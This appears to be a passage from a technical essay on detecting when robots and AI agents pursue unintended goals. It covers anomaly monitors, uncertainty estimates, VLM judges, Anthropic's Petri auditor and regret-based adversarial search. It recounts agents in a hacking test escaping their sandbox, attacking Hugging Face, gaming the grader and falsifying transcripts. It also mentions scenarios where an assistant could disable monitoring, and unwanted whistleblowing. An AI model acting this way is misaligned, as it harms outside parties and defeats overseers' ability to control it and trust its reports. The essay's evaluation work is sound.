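An unfamiliar rug and an unfamiliar shelf colour may look equally strange to a monitor. Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, try to keep only the anomalies that matter, by looking at pairs of objects such as a gripper and a cup, or a cup and a bowl. Before deployment, a vision-language model studies successful demonstrations, describes the task and judges how important each pair is at each stage. Smaller networks learn to reproduce these judgements, so the robot does not have to consult the large model while it works. The monitor raises an alarm at time $t$ if

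$$\max_k\ \mathbb{1}[\hat r_t^k>0.5]\;\mathbb{1}[s_t^k>\theta^k]=1$$

where $\hat r_t^k$ is the estimated importance of pair $k$, $s_t^k$ is the anomaly score for its current arrangement, and $\theta^k$ is a threshold from the successful demonstrations. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an odd arrangement of an unimportant pair has no effect.

In 178 runs of three real tasks, the monitor caught 58.5 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 11.6 per cent of successful runs. Without the importance test, it caught 85.9 per cent of failures but also flagged 69.8 per cent of successful runs. Most of the unusual arrangements in successful runs were therefore harmless, and the monitor needed information about the task to discard them.

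The vision-language model got that information from the demonstrations, by working out the task from pictures of successful runs. In the warehouse, all the pictures would show a parcel on a blue shelf. The model might reasonably describe the task as putting parcels on the blue shelf, and then treat the parcel and the blue shelf as the important pair. The monitor would have learned the robot's unintended goal from the same evidence as the robot did. Giving the model the right description by hand would fix this, but someone would have to write the goal down.

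Schneider and colleagues also say that their method can miss small position errors and failures that involve something other than the listed objects or a property of the whole scene. Their score for each pair of objects uses only the objects' shapes and positions, so the writing on a parcel would presumably not affect it.

#### Uncertainty about what was learned

An agent's actions can vary for two reasons. Several actions may be equally good, or the training data may leave open which action is right. Researchers call the second kind epistemic uncertainty, and Lee and Har separate it from the first by splitting the variance of the action $a$ in situation $x$, given training data $\mathcal D$:

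$$\operatorname{Var}(a\mid x,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid x,\theta)]+\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\mathbb E(a\mid x,\theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. The first term is the variation that remains when the weights are fixed, and the second is the disagreement between different sets of weights that the data would support. In principle, this disagreement is the signal a tester needs. Training in the warehouse supports both "go to the addressed shelf" and "go to the blue shelf", so networks that had learned different rules would disagree once someone swapped the shelves.

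Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large network, so Lee and Har approximate it by making four copies of the network with small random changes to the weights and comparing their plans with the original's. Suppose −1 means turning left towards the blue shelf and +1 means turning right towards the addressed shelf. The variance is 0.64 if one of the five networks turns right and the rest turn left, and zero if all five turn left.

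The tests covered 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, new surroundings or altered objects. The performance measure was the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability averaged 0.866, and it was higher than for repeated sampling of a single network in all 12 groups of tests. In one run, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate that had been moved. It picked up the bowl competently but put it down where the plate had been in training. The score crossed its threshold before the robot put the bowl down.

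This is the closest robotic counterpart to the moved coin in these studies, and it shows that a competent error of this kind can look unusual. However, it is a single example that Lee and Har chose as an illustration. The score reached 0.961 in the example's group but only 0.640 in another group with moved objects. Measures of unfamiliarity were even less consistent. One fell to 0.362, which means that successful runs usually looked stranger than failed ones.

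A small change to the weights also produces only a network close to the trained one. If the trained network firmly follows blue, its near copies probably do too. Training several networks from scratch gives more variety, but perhaps not the right kind. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, cite evidence that separately trained networks often end up computing similar functions. Brown and Young's maze agents suggest the same, since most of them gave more weight to shape than to colour. Networks that share a preference for the unintended goal will agree with one another even when the intended goal calls for a different action.

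Keller and colleagues measure distance from the training data instead of using extra networks. If the reference set contained a single observation, their score for a new observation at distance $r$ in the network's features would be roughly $1-\exp(-r^2/\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ sets the scale. The score would be close to 0 at $r=0$, 0.63 at $r=\ell$ and 0.98 at $r=2\ell$. They report that a score on the mixed features of all inputs can detect unfamiliar combinations of individually familiar inputs. Swapped shelves are such a combination, since the robot has seen every label and every colour before.

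Their method assumes that the features separate unfamiliar observations from familiar ones, but they don't enforce this during training. Features can collapse, mapping different scenes to nearly the same point. If Trinh and colleagues are right about CoinRun, the agent computes nearly the same features for a level with a coin in the middle as for a level with no coin. Then $r$ and the score are both close to 0.

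### How many alarms are real

Schneider and colleagues' monitor flagged 79 failed runs and 5 successful ones, so 94 per cent of its alarms were correct. But the researchers had deliberately disturbed the scenes, and 135 of the 178 runs failed. Failures may be much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms could be false.

Consider a hypothetical robot for which 1 per cent of runs are wrong. Suppose its monitor catches 44 per cent of the wrong runs, as Sentinel's consistency score did with consistent failures, and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of acceptable runs.

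| In 10,000 runs | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 539 | 9,461 | 10,000 |

Only 44 of the 539 alarms, about 8 per cent, are real. Adding the vision-language model raises the detection rate to roughly 93 per cent and the false alarm rate to roughly 12 per cent, so about 7 per cent of alarms are real. The monitor then finds about twice as many wrong runs, but a person has to check more than twice as many alarms.

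A person who reviewed 539 randomly chosen runs would expect to find five or six wrong ones, so reviewing the runs that raised alarms still finds eight times as many. That helps if the reviewer can recognize a wrong run. A reviewer who watches a tidy delivery to the blue shelf and doesn't check the label will dismiss a real alarm along with the false ones.

To make half of the alarms real at the same detection rate, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.44 per cent. Under the threshold formula, they would need at least 224 successful calibration runs to guarantee that rate. The higher threshold would also miss some of the 44 wrong runs that the lower one catches.

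A tester might try to use the monitor as a failure predicate, marking every run that sets off an alarm, and estimate the rate of wrong runs from the rate of alarms. If $w$ is the share of wrong runs, $t$ the share of wrong runs that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of acceptable runs that it flags, then

$$P(\text{alarm})=tw+f(1-w),\qquad w=\frac{P(\text{alarm})-f}{t-f}$$

In the illustration, alarms occur in 5.39 per cent of runs and $f$ is 5 per cent. With $t=0.44$, the formula correctly gives $w$ as 1 per cent. But the tester doesn't know $t$, because nobody has identified the goal that the monitor has to detect. If $t$ were 0.93, the same alarm rate would mean that 0.4 per cent of runs were wrong, and if it were 0.10, it would mean 7.8 per cent. The alarm rate depends less on $w$ as $t$ approaches $f$, and not at all when the two are equal. Rare-event methods could estimate the alarm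 rate very precisely without narrowing the range of possible values for $w$.

### When the unintended goal is part of what is normal

An anomaly score is most likely to catch the pursuit of an unintended goal when the situation that distinguishes it from the intended goal is new and the features represent what is new about it. A warehouse with swapped shelves meets both conditions if nobody swapped shelves in the reference runs and the network has features for both the label and the colour. The alarm could then sound before the robot moves, but it would only indicate that the situation is unfamiliar. Someone would still have to read the label to find out which shelf is right.

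The moved coin was as new as the swapped shelves, but the agent's features apparently did not represent it. A monitor can use the raw image instead, as one of the Deep-SVDD scores did, but the coin is only a few pixels and is hard to detect among all the other changes in the scene. Designing the monitor to track the coin would help, but only someone who already suspects that the coin matters would do that.

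If the reference runs already include wrong deliveries, even perfect features may not help. Suppose engineers record runs in a warehouse where the shelves are swapped in a fifth of them, and discard only the runs with collisions. A fifth of the runs they keep as successful are then deliveries to the wrong shelf. To limit false alarms, the monitor is calibrated to flag at most 5 per cent of runs like these, so it can catch at most a quarter of the wrong deliveries, however strange they look. Checking the labels before approving the runs would remove this limit, but that requires the predicate the score was supposed to replace. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual causes inside the agent instead of unusual scenes or movements, but it also depends on a set of trusted runs.

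If the shelves were never swapped, every reference run is a correct delivery that ends at a blue shelf. A score based on where the robot goes would then rate going to a blue shelf as normal. After a swap, the score would flag a robot that reads the label and turns towards a green shelf, but not one that heads for blue, because heading for blue matches the reference runs.

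## Is a wrong outcome easier to recognize than to define?

When a robot leaves a parcel on the wrong shelf, a warehouse worker who reads the label can spot the mistake at once, even if no anomaly score rose and nobody had thought about shelf colours. If most spec bugs are as obvious after discovery as Hollander claims, a tester could leave the failure predicate incomplete and rely on judges to read the runs.

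A predicate $F(\tau)$ uses only quantities that its author chose in advance, such as the distance to a shelf. A judge's verdict is closer to a function $J(\tau,g)$, where $g$ describes the task in ordinary words. The description can be short because the judge supplies the unstated requirements. Most people asked whether the robot "delivered the parcel properly" would say no if the parcel was on the wrong shelf or arrived crushed, although the description mentions neither problem.

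In practice a judge sees a video, a few photographs or a transcript, not the trajectory itself. If the camera never shows the label, careful watching won't reveal a wrong address. The tester can add the address to the record, but only after realizing that it matters. Judges also disagree about the same run, whereas a coded predicate returns the same result for it every time.

### Rubrics and open-ended review

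Testers often give a judge a rubric, which is a fixed list of questions or scales. A rubric for the warehouse might ask whether the robot put the parcel on a shelf, kept clear of people and handled the parcel gently. The robot that follows blue would get full marks. Writing a rubric therefore takes nearly as much foresight as writing a predicate, and only saves the work of turning a word like "gently" into forces and speeds.

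In an open-ended review, the judge reports anything the warehouse's owner would object to. The person who requests the review doesn't need to know much about possible failures, but the judge has to know what the owner wants and notice when a run departs from it. A report of no problems is also harder to interpret than a rubric answer. The judge may have checked the shelf or never looked at it, whereas a "yes" to a rubric question about the address is at least a statement about the address.

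Some unintended goals can't be detected from a single run by either method. Each needlessly expensive prescription from Hollander's medical AI might look reasonable on its own, but someone who read 200 of its prescriptions together might notice that it nearly always chose the more expensive drug. That reviewer would be judging the agent rather than marking any one trajectory as failed.

### Robots and wrong objects

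Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained a vision-language model with eight billion parameters to judge whether each step of a robot arm's task succeeded. The model receives the instruction, a description of the step, and pictures from before and after it, then writes out its reasoning before answering. It also checks plans before the robot moves by comparing a written list of steps with the instruction and a picture of the scene.

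Recordings of failures are scarce, so Pacaud and colleagues made failures out of successful demonstrations. In a simulator, they changed the robot's actions. For many of the recordings of real robots, they kept the pictures but changed the instruction. For example, they might pair a video of a robot putting a spoon in a pot with an instruction to put the spoon in the sink. These relabeled recordings are very close to the competent pursuit of an unintended goal, because the robot moves exactly as it did when it succeeded. An anomaly score based only on the pictures and movements could not detect the failure, so a judge has to compare them with the instruction.

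On four test sets, Guardian correctly passed 91 per cent of successful executions and 92 per cent of valid plans. Its detection rate for failures depended on what had gone wrong:

| What went wrong | Detected in executions | Detected in plans |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 96% | – |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% | – |
| Gripper did not close | 86% | – |
| Wrong object | 85% | 63% |
| Wrong final state or placement | 61% | 90% |
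| Missing step | – | 86% |
| Steps in the wrong order | – | 88% |
| Contradictory steps | – | 100% |

The delivery robot handles the right parcel and puts it in the wrong place, so the most comparable figure is 61 per cent. The mistake might be easier to catch in a written plan to take the parcel to the blue shelf, since the judge could compare two pieces of text. But many robots, like this one, go straight from camera image to movement without writing a plan.

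Most of Guardian's mistakes as a judge came from misreading the pictures. A person read its reasoning for 300 samples from three test sets and looked for the first error in each wrong verdict. That error was an inaccurate description of the pictures in 68, 75 and 93 per cent of cases on the three sets. In the rest, the description was correct but the conclusion was wrong. Giving such a judge more information about the intended goal would not correct most of its errors, unless that information also indicated where to look.

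False alarms do harm when a robot acts on the verdicts. Pacaud and colleagues let a judge trigger retries on a real robot arm in three tasks. Without a judge, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 ordinary runs. It succeeded in 28 when the judge was a general model not trained on failures, and in 44 when the judge was Guardian. Guardian helped more when people moved objects or swapped in the wrong ones during the run, raising successes from 9 in 60 to 38.

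### How often robots choose the wrong target

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, examined failures of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model that controls a household robot, in simulated kitchens. An earlier evaluation had produced 2,413 valid runs, 893 of which failed. They sampled 193 of these failures and labelled the earliest visible error that diverted the robot from its task. After weighting for the mix of tasks, they estimate that the robot chose the wrong target in 24 per cent of failures. Asked to move a chicken drumstick to the freezer, for example, it picked up a banana. They relabelled 45 of the runs, reached a definite answer for 44, and gave 38 of those the same label as before.

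The 24 per cent is a share of the failures that the simulator marked, and its predicate for each task included the goal, so the figure does not measure how many failures a predicate misses. It does suggest that roughly 9 per cent of all runs involved a wrong target. A tester who marked only collisions and dropped objects could have passed many of those runs. Not all of them would count as goal misgeneralization, because a robot that can't tell a peeler from a knife lacks a skill, and its choice of the knife is weak evidence about its goal.

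The study aimed to have a vision-language model supervise the robot. Shen and colleagues argue that a general model can judge, without preparation for each task, which object the robot should act on and whether a step is complete, because the instruction and the scene provide enough information. With GPT-6 Astra as the supervisor, their system, RoboHarness-Zero, completed 6 of the 20 scenes in which the robot alone had chosen the wrong target. That figure reflects both noticing the error and correcting it, and correcting it was often harder.

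A supervisor with the right instruction can still track the wrong sign of progress. In one development run, the robot had to put a loaf of bread in a basket and carry the basket to a counter. An early version of RoboHarness-Zero kept crediting the robot for holding the loaf as it drove through the kitchen, even after the basket had disappeared from view. RoboHarness-Zero reported a failure only after the robot had put the loaf down on a bare counter.

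### Two readings of the same kind of error

Guardian's detection rates come largely from tests on failures generated by the same procedure as its training data. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automated judges more broadly, on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures a judge detects and the share of successes it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

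This measure matters because a judge can appear accurate by always giving the more common answer. One specialist model, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81 per cent on a test set in which 80 per cent of the runs were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues gave it 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that require precise contact between parts. Guardian scored 0.85 on one of its own test sets but averaged about 0.60 on the eleven sources its developers had not built, slightly below the general model they had trained it from. The 61 and 85 per cent figures in the table may not hold in a warehouse.

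Navasardyan and colleagues also examined some of the errors by hand, and their reading seems to contradict Guardian's. In Guardian, Pacaud and colleagues conclude that semantic mistakes dominate, meaning those where the robot's action does not match the instruction. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges mostly caught semantic failures and mostly missed physical ones.

Much of the conflict comes from how the two papers sort failures. Pacaud and colleagues count a wrong placement as semantic, while Navasardyan and colleagues count an object released in the wrong place as physical. Both found that judges usually notice when a robot handles the wrong object but have more trouble when it puts the right object in the wrong place. The low figure for wrong objects in plans can't be compared, because FailBench contains no plans.

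They do differ over failed grasps. Guardian detected 86 to 89 per cent of them, while Navasardyan and colleagues list them among the failures that judges mostly missed. Guardian had trained on thousands of artificial failures, and a gripper that stays wide open is easier to see than one that closes just short of an object. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected a small share of the errors by hand, mostly from a different model, Gemma-4-31B-it. They followed no fixed protocol and say that none of the inspection's findings are statistically supported. Guardian's rates are measurements, but they cover one model on a narrower set of failures.

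A wrong-shelf error falls in the harder group on either reading. It may still be easier to recognize than most errors in that group, because many of the misplacements in these tests are off by only centimetres, and a warehouse shelf can carry a large sign.

#### Judges that assume success

Gemma often identified the doubtful point in a run but passed the run anyway. It raised but did not resolve whether a toy was inside a drawer or only at the opening, and called the attempt a success. It also counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a judge that passes a run unless failure is proven and seems to score the approach more than the outcome. An agent that competently pursues an unintended goal would benefit from such a judge, because its approach looks good.

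More reasoning is unlikely to fix the errors, since Gemma's reasoning was longer on average when it was wrong (1,868 characters against 1,464). A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, only slightly better than the best judge alone (0.76).

Telling the judge where to look worked somewhat better. Navasardyan and colleagues gave a model four frames and the instruction, and asked it to mark the part of the picture that would show whether the robot had succeeded. The judge then saw only that part. This changed 223 wrong verdicts to right ones and 160 right ones to wrong ones, and raised the best judge's average from 0.773 to 0.797. But choosing the region already requires some understanding of the goal. For a delivery, the region would have to include both the label and the shelf.

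### Auditing language-model agents

Transcripts are much easier for a judge to interpret than pictures, but it is often less clear which outcome is acceptable. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates both the tests and the judging. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a short paragraph that describes a scenario and what to look for. A language model called the auditor plays the users and simulates the tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. In one scenario, a clinical assistant learns from a memo that administrators will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The assistant also has access to a file it could use to disable the monitoring.

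A judge, another language model, then reads the transcript. It picks out passages as evidence before writing its summary and scores, which makes it less likely to invent details. The default rubric has 36 dimensions. Some name particular behaviours, such as deceiving the user, and others are deliberately broad, such as "misaligned behavior" and "needs attention", so the judging is partly a fixed rubric and partly an open-ended review.

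Judges occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned even though the rubric explicitly told them not to, apparently because they had seen something worth reporting. Other broad dimensions proved unexpectedly useful because they gave judges somewhere else to record it. So a judge can flag behaviour that falls outside its instructions, although this is an informal observation. Anthropic presents it as a calibration problem rather than as a series of discoveries.

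Anthropic considers its default judge fairly reasonable but expects people to disagree about what counts as misaligned. It advises users to adapt the rubric and compare the scores with a small set of human-reviewed transcripts before relying on the judge at scale. The comparison needs repeating when the rubric or the task changes, because a judge whose scores match reviewers' judgments about deceiving users may not match their judgments about needless spending.

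Whether a model's whistleblowing counts as a wrong outcome can depend heavily on what its designers want. Some models, placed as agents in fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. A reader might admire this, but Anthropic considers it generally inappropriate for current systems, which often see only part of a situation and misunderstand it. Some models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. Almost anyone would recognize that as a mistake, but judging the serious cases requires knowing the developer's policy.

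In a pilot study, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Anthropic used several judges as a precaution, and there was slight evidence that some of them favoured models from their own family. Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, because many of the scenarios do not try to elicit the behaviour in question. The scenarios are also not a sample from ordinary use, so their average score can't be used as an estimate of $P(B)$, the probability of an unacceptable run under the nominal distribution.

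Petri's judge works only from the transcript, while some audits for hidden objectives also examine the model's internals. Petri also depends on people for ideas about what to test. Anthropic found that models were good at writing variations on a scenario but not particularly good at inventing one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for their hacking skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each task required an agent to obtain a secret string, the flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader checked only whether the flag was correct, not how the agent got it.

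Most of the agents involved in the attack already had the right flag by cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores. These agents had read about the test online and wrongly believed that the grader would also check their method. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, but agrees that reasoning about the grader led many agents to continue. On both accounts, the agents appeared to be pursuing a passing grade rather than the skill the test was meant to measure.

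A predicate that checked the flag would have passed these runs. A judge reading them could have objected without a special rule, since some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds. But someone has to read the record and report what they find. An OpenAI team had seen related activity in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not learn of its significance. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

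Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and it connected its agents with the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that when OpenAI asked for its credentials to be revoked, it learned that they already had been. So OpenAI staff noticed the early signs, but Hugging Face was the first to report the attack.

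OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. The test ran with reduced safeguards, so this claim is a judgement made after the event. OpenAI also used hindsight to improve its monitor for the investigation, so the improved monitor's success is weak evidence of what an earlier one would have caught.

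The incident also showed a danger in relying on transcripts. Because the agents expected a grader to read theirs, they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified parts in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents tried to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a person reading the transcript would see the same false record.

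### Reviewing a random sample of unmarked runs

An imperfect judge can still give the tester something that the failure estimate can't, namely an upper limit on how often unmarked runs are unacceptable. Let $m$ be the share of unmarked runs that are wrong, so that

$$P(B\cap E^c)=m\,\big(1-P(E)\big)$$

The tester draws $n$ runs at random from those that the predicate did not mark, and a reviewer examines each one. Suppose the reviewer detects a share $t$ of the wrong runs. The chance of finding none at all is then $(1-tm)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on $m$:

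$$m_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{t}\approx\frac{3}{nt}$$

If a perfect reviewer finds no wrong outcomes in 300 runs, the bound is 0.99 per cent. If the reviewer detects only 60 per cent of wrong outcomes, about Guardian's rate for wrong placements, and also finds none, the bound is 1.7 per cent. With a collision rate of 0.001 in the warehouse, finding no wrong outcomes with the perfect reviewer would limit $P(B)$ to about 1.1 per cent.

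For the robot that follows blue, a sample of 300 unmarked runs would contain 15 wrong deliveries on average, and the imperfect reviewer, who catches 60 per cent of them, would find nine. Dividing the observed rate of 3 per cent by 0.6 gives the true rate of 5 per cent. Reading 300 runs at a minute each takes five hours, much less time than building a simulator.

If the reviewer is a model, people have to check the runs it flags. Guardian wrongly failed 9 per cent of successful executions, so it would flag about 27 runs in a sample of 300 acceptable ones. The tester can count the sample as clean only after someone has checked those 27 and found nothing wrong.

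#### The reviewer's detection rate

The weak point of this calculation is $t$. A tester can estimate it by hiding known errors among the runs and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 30 of 50, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 45 per cent, which would raise the bound from 1.7 to 2.2 per cent. But the tester has to know what kind of error to plant. A reviewer who finds every crushed parcel may never read a label, in which case $t$ would be zero for wrong deliveries and a clean sample would put no limit on their frequency.

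A second reviewer helps if the two miss different errors. Two independent reviewers who each detect 60 per cent of errors would together detect 84 per cent, which lowers the bound to 1.2 per cent. But automated judges are not fully independent. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues set aside two judges that nearly always answered "failure", and the remaining eleven all misjudged the same 59 attempts.

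The runs also have to come from the conditions the tester cares about. Runs that AST has steered towards collisions would be a misleading sample. If the agent might behave differently under test, the runs have to come from actual use.

Random review works poorly for rare errors. If someone swapped the shelves in one run in 10,000, a sample of 300 runs would have a 3 per cent chance of including at least one swap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000, a perfect reviewer would have to watch about 30,000 runs without finding an error, which would take 500 hours at a minute per run.

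## Can a search find the situations where the goals differ?

If a simulator never swaps the shelves, even a careful reviewer or a perfect scoring rule can't find a wrong delivery in it. A tester who suspected that shelf colour mattered could add some swaps. Otherwise, the tester needs a search that can, without guessing the unintended goal, reach situations where the goals differ.

### Searching for regret

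One such search uses an adversary, a program that proposes environments and keeps those in which the agent does badly. The adversary measures "badly" by regret. For an agent with policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, with $R$ as the intended goal, the regret is

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

The first term is the highest average score any policy could achieve on that level, and the second is the agent's average score. The formula contains the intended goal but not the unintended one.

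Regret gives a very different ranking of levels from a search for collisions or deaths. Consider two CoinRun levels in which the coin is worth 1:

| Level | Does the character die? | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pit that no agent can jump blocks the way to the coin | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The coin is in easy reach mid-level, and the agent runs past it | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

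A search for deaths would select the level with the pit, and a search for regret would select the level with the moved coin, but a search for low scores could not distinguish between them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues built an adversary that searched for low scores in a maze game, usually about 80 per cent of the levels it collected were impossible to solve, compared with 18 per cent or fewer of randomly generated levels. Agents trained on the adversary's levels did not become competent at anything.

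Suppose again that in the warehouse a correct delivery is worth 1, an undelivered parcel 0 and a delivery to the wrong shelf −2. In dense traffic with the shelves in their usual places, the robot that follows blue collides in a tenth of runs and scores 0.9 on average, so its regret is 0.1 if a better driver could avoid every collision. In light traffic with swapped shelves, it always scores −2, so its regret is 3. A regret search therefore strongly favors swapping the shelves, whereas AST favors leaving them in place.

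Regret search doesn't account for how probable a level is, so it can show that a bad situation exists but not how often it will arise. Estimating that frequency would still require a threshold on regret and the usual rare-event methods.

### Training against the adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues developed this idea to train agents, but the same adversary can be used to search for test levels. They compare ordinary training, which maximizes the average score on a fixed mix of levels, with training that minimizes the worst regret an adversary can find. Ordinary training can produce an agent with the wrong goal if levels where the goals differ are rare enough. They prove that this can't happen when training minimizes the worst regret, provided that the agent can observe everything about the level.

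The proof is short. If the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can do as well as possible on all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent that training has brought within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels the adversary could choose. Later use is one such mix, so

$$G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})\le\max_{\Lambda}G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon$$

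where $\Lambda$ stands for a mix of levels. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, half a per cent of training levels are distinguishing, and in later use all of them are, with a margin of 0.9. Ordinary training could then stop at an agent that loses more than 0.9 in use, while the regret guarantee limits the loss to 0.01. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary is able to propose.

It also weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose a smudged label leaves two shelves equally likely to be right. The most careful robot would leave the parcel undelivered and score 0, but its regret would be 1, because the formula compares it with a robot that happens to choose correctly. An adversary can keep proposing smudged labels, and once the robot's regret on other levels falls below 1, training gives the robot no incentive to improve on those levels. A tester could also mistake this unavoidable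 regret for a fault.

#### The maze experiments

The experiments used three maze games on a 13 by 13 grid, each with an unintended goal that usually led to the same behaviour as the intended one. In the game with keys and chests, training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The levels that distinguished the two goals had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that valued keys for themselves would waste time collecting them.

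| Game | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with zero and 100 per cent as well, and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. Below the threshold shares in the table, agents trained in the ordinary way misgeneralized. They stayed competent on ordinary levels and scored well on the unintended goal on distinguishing levels, so their low scores on the intended goal did not come from a lack of skill. Two of these thresholds are well above the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun.

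Regret-based training usually worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. The simpler of the two adversaries kept the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also edited levels by adding or removing walls or moving the mouse's starting point. In the game with cheese in the corner, both adversaries prevented misgeneralization when 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

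At that rate, 200 million steps of ordinary training would include only about 16 distinguishing levels among more than 1.5 million. ACCEL needs to find only one of them. The agent's regret on that level is high, so ACCEL keeps it and makes altered copies in which the cheese is still away from the corner. In the game with the dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

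These results come from small mazes with planted goals. In the dish game, the researchers showed the agent the dish's position six times over to make the agent more likely to pursue it. When they showed it only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust. Regret-based training also left gaps. When individual agents were tested with the cheese in 122 different places, some still failed at isolated positions.

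### Estimating the best achievable score

Calculating regret requires knowing how well the best policy would do. In the mazes, a path-finding algorithm could work this out exactly. For keys and chests, this meant comparing 21,600 possible collection orders on every level. A tester could do something similar in the warehouse, where the best score is 1 whenever there is a clear route to the addressed shelf.

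No such calculation exists for most tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one attempt to estimate it better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a common substitute for the best possible score, which is the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. With keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance on levels that distinguish the goals, so this substitute was too low, and ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training.

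The weakness matters more for a finished agent, which no longer explores. If the delivery robot always goes to the blue shelf, its highest recorded score on a level with swapped shelves is −2, the same as its average, so the estimated regret is zero. *Dreaming in Code* instead uses learnability, which is high for levels that the agent solves only some of the time. A common version is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 0.25 for a robot that chooses the right shelf half the time and zero for one that never does. Neither measure can therefore detect an agent that always pursues the wrong goal.

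A tester can avoid this by comparing the agent with other agents. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) compared TiZero, a finished system that plays simulated eleven-a-side football, with 48 versions of it saved during training and three simple bots. If any of these 51 reference players did better than TiZero from the same starting position, the best possible player must do at least as well as that reference player, so the difference between the reference player's result and TiZero's is a lower limit on TiZero's regret.

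The search sorted starting positions into 160 cells by where the ball was, with a separate grid for each reference player. It repeatedly picked a stored position, moved the players and the ball slightly, estimated the regret by averaging four repetitions, and kept the new position if it had higher regret than the one already in its cell. It found positions where weaker players outperformed TiZero. In some, TiZero was ineffective near the opponent's goal or handled the offside rule badly, and in others it scored own goals.

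This shows that regret search can find faults in a finished, highly skilled agent, though these faults look more like gaps in skill than the pursuit of another goal. A person would have to watch the runs to tell the difference. If every reference player shares the agent's unintended goal, the estimated regret will be close to zero.

### Levels and scores that the search depends on

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the adversary can use distinguishing levels once it finds them, and that the score on those levels reliably reflects the intended goal. They do not assume that anyone knows the unintended goal or which levels are distinguishing.

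In their experiments, regret-based training failed when the training levels included no such levels and ACCEL's edits could not create any. It succeeded when an edit could move the cheese to a random place. The person who wrote that edit had to realise that the cheese's position might vary, but did not have to suspect that the mouse was heading for the corner. Similarly, a programmer could make every colour, position and label in the warehouse simulator adjustable without suspecting any particular unintended goal. But a robot that reads labels only when it detects a simulator would still have zero regret on every level.

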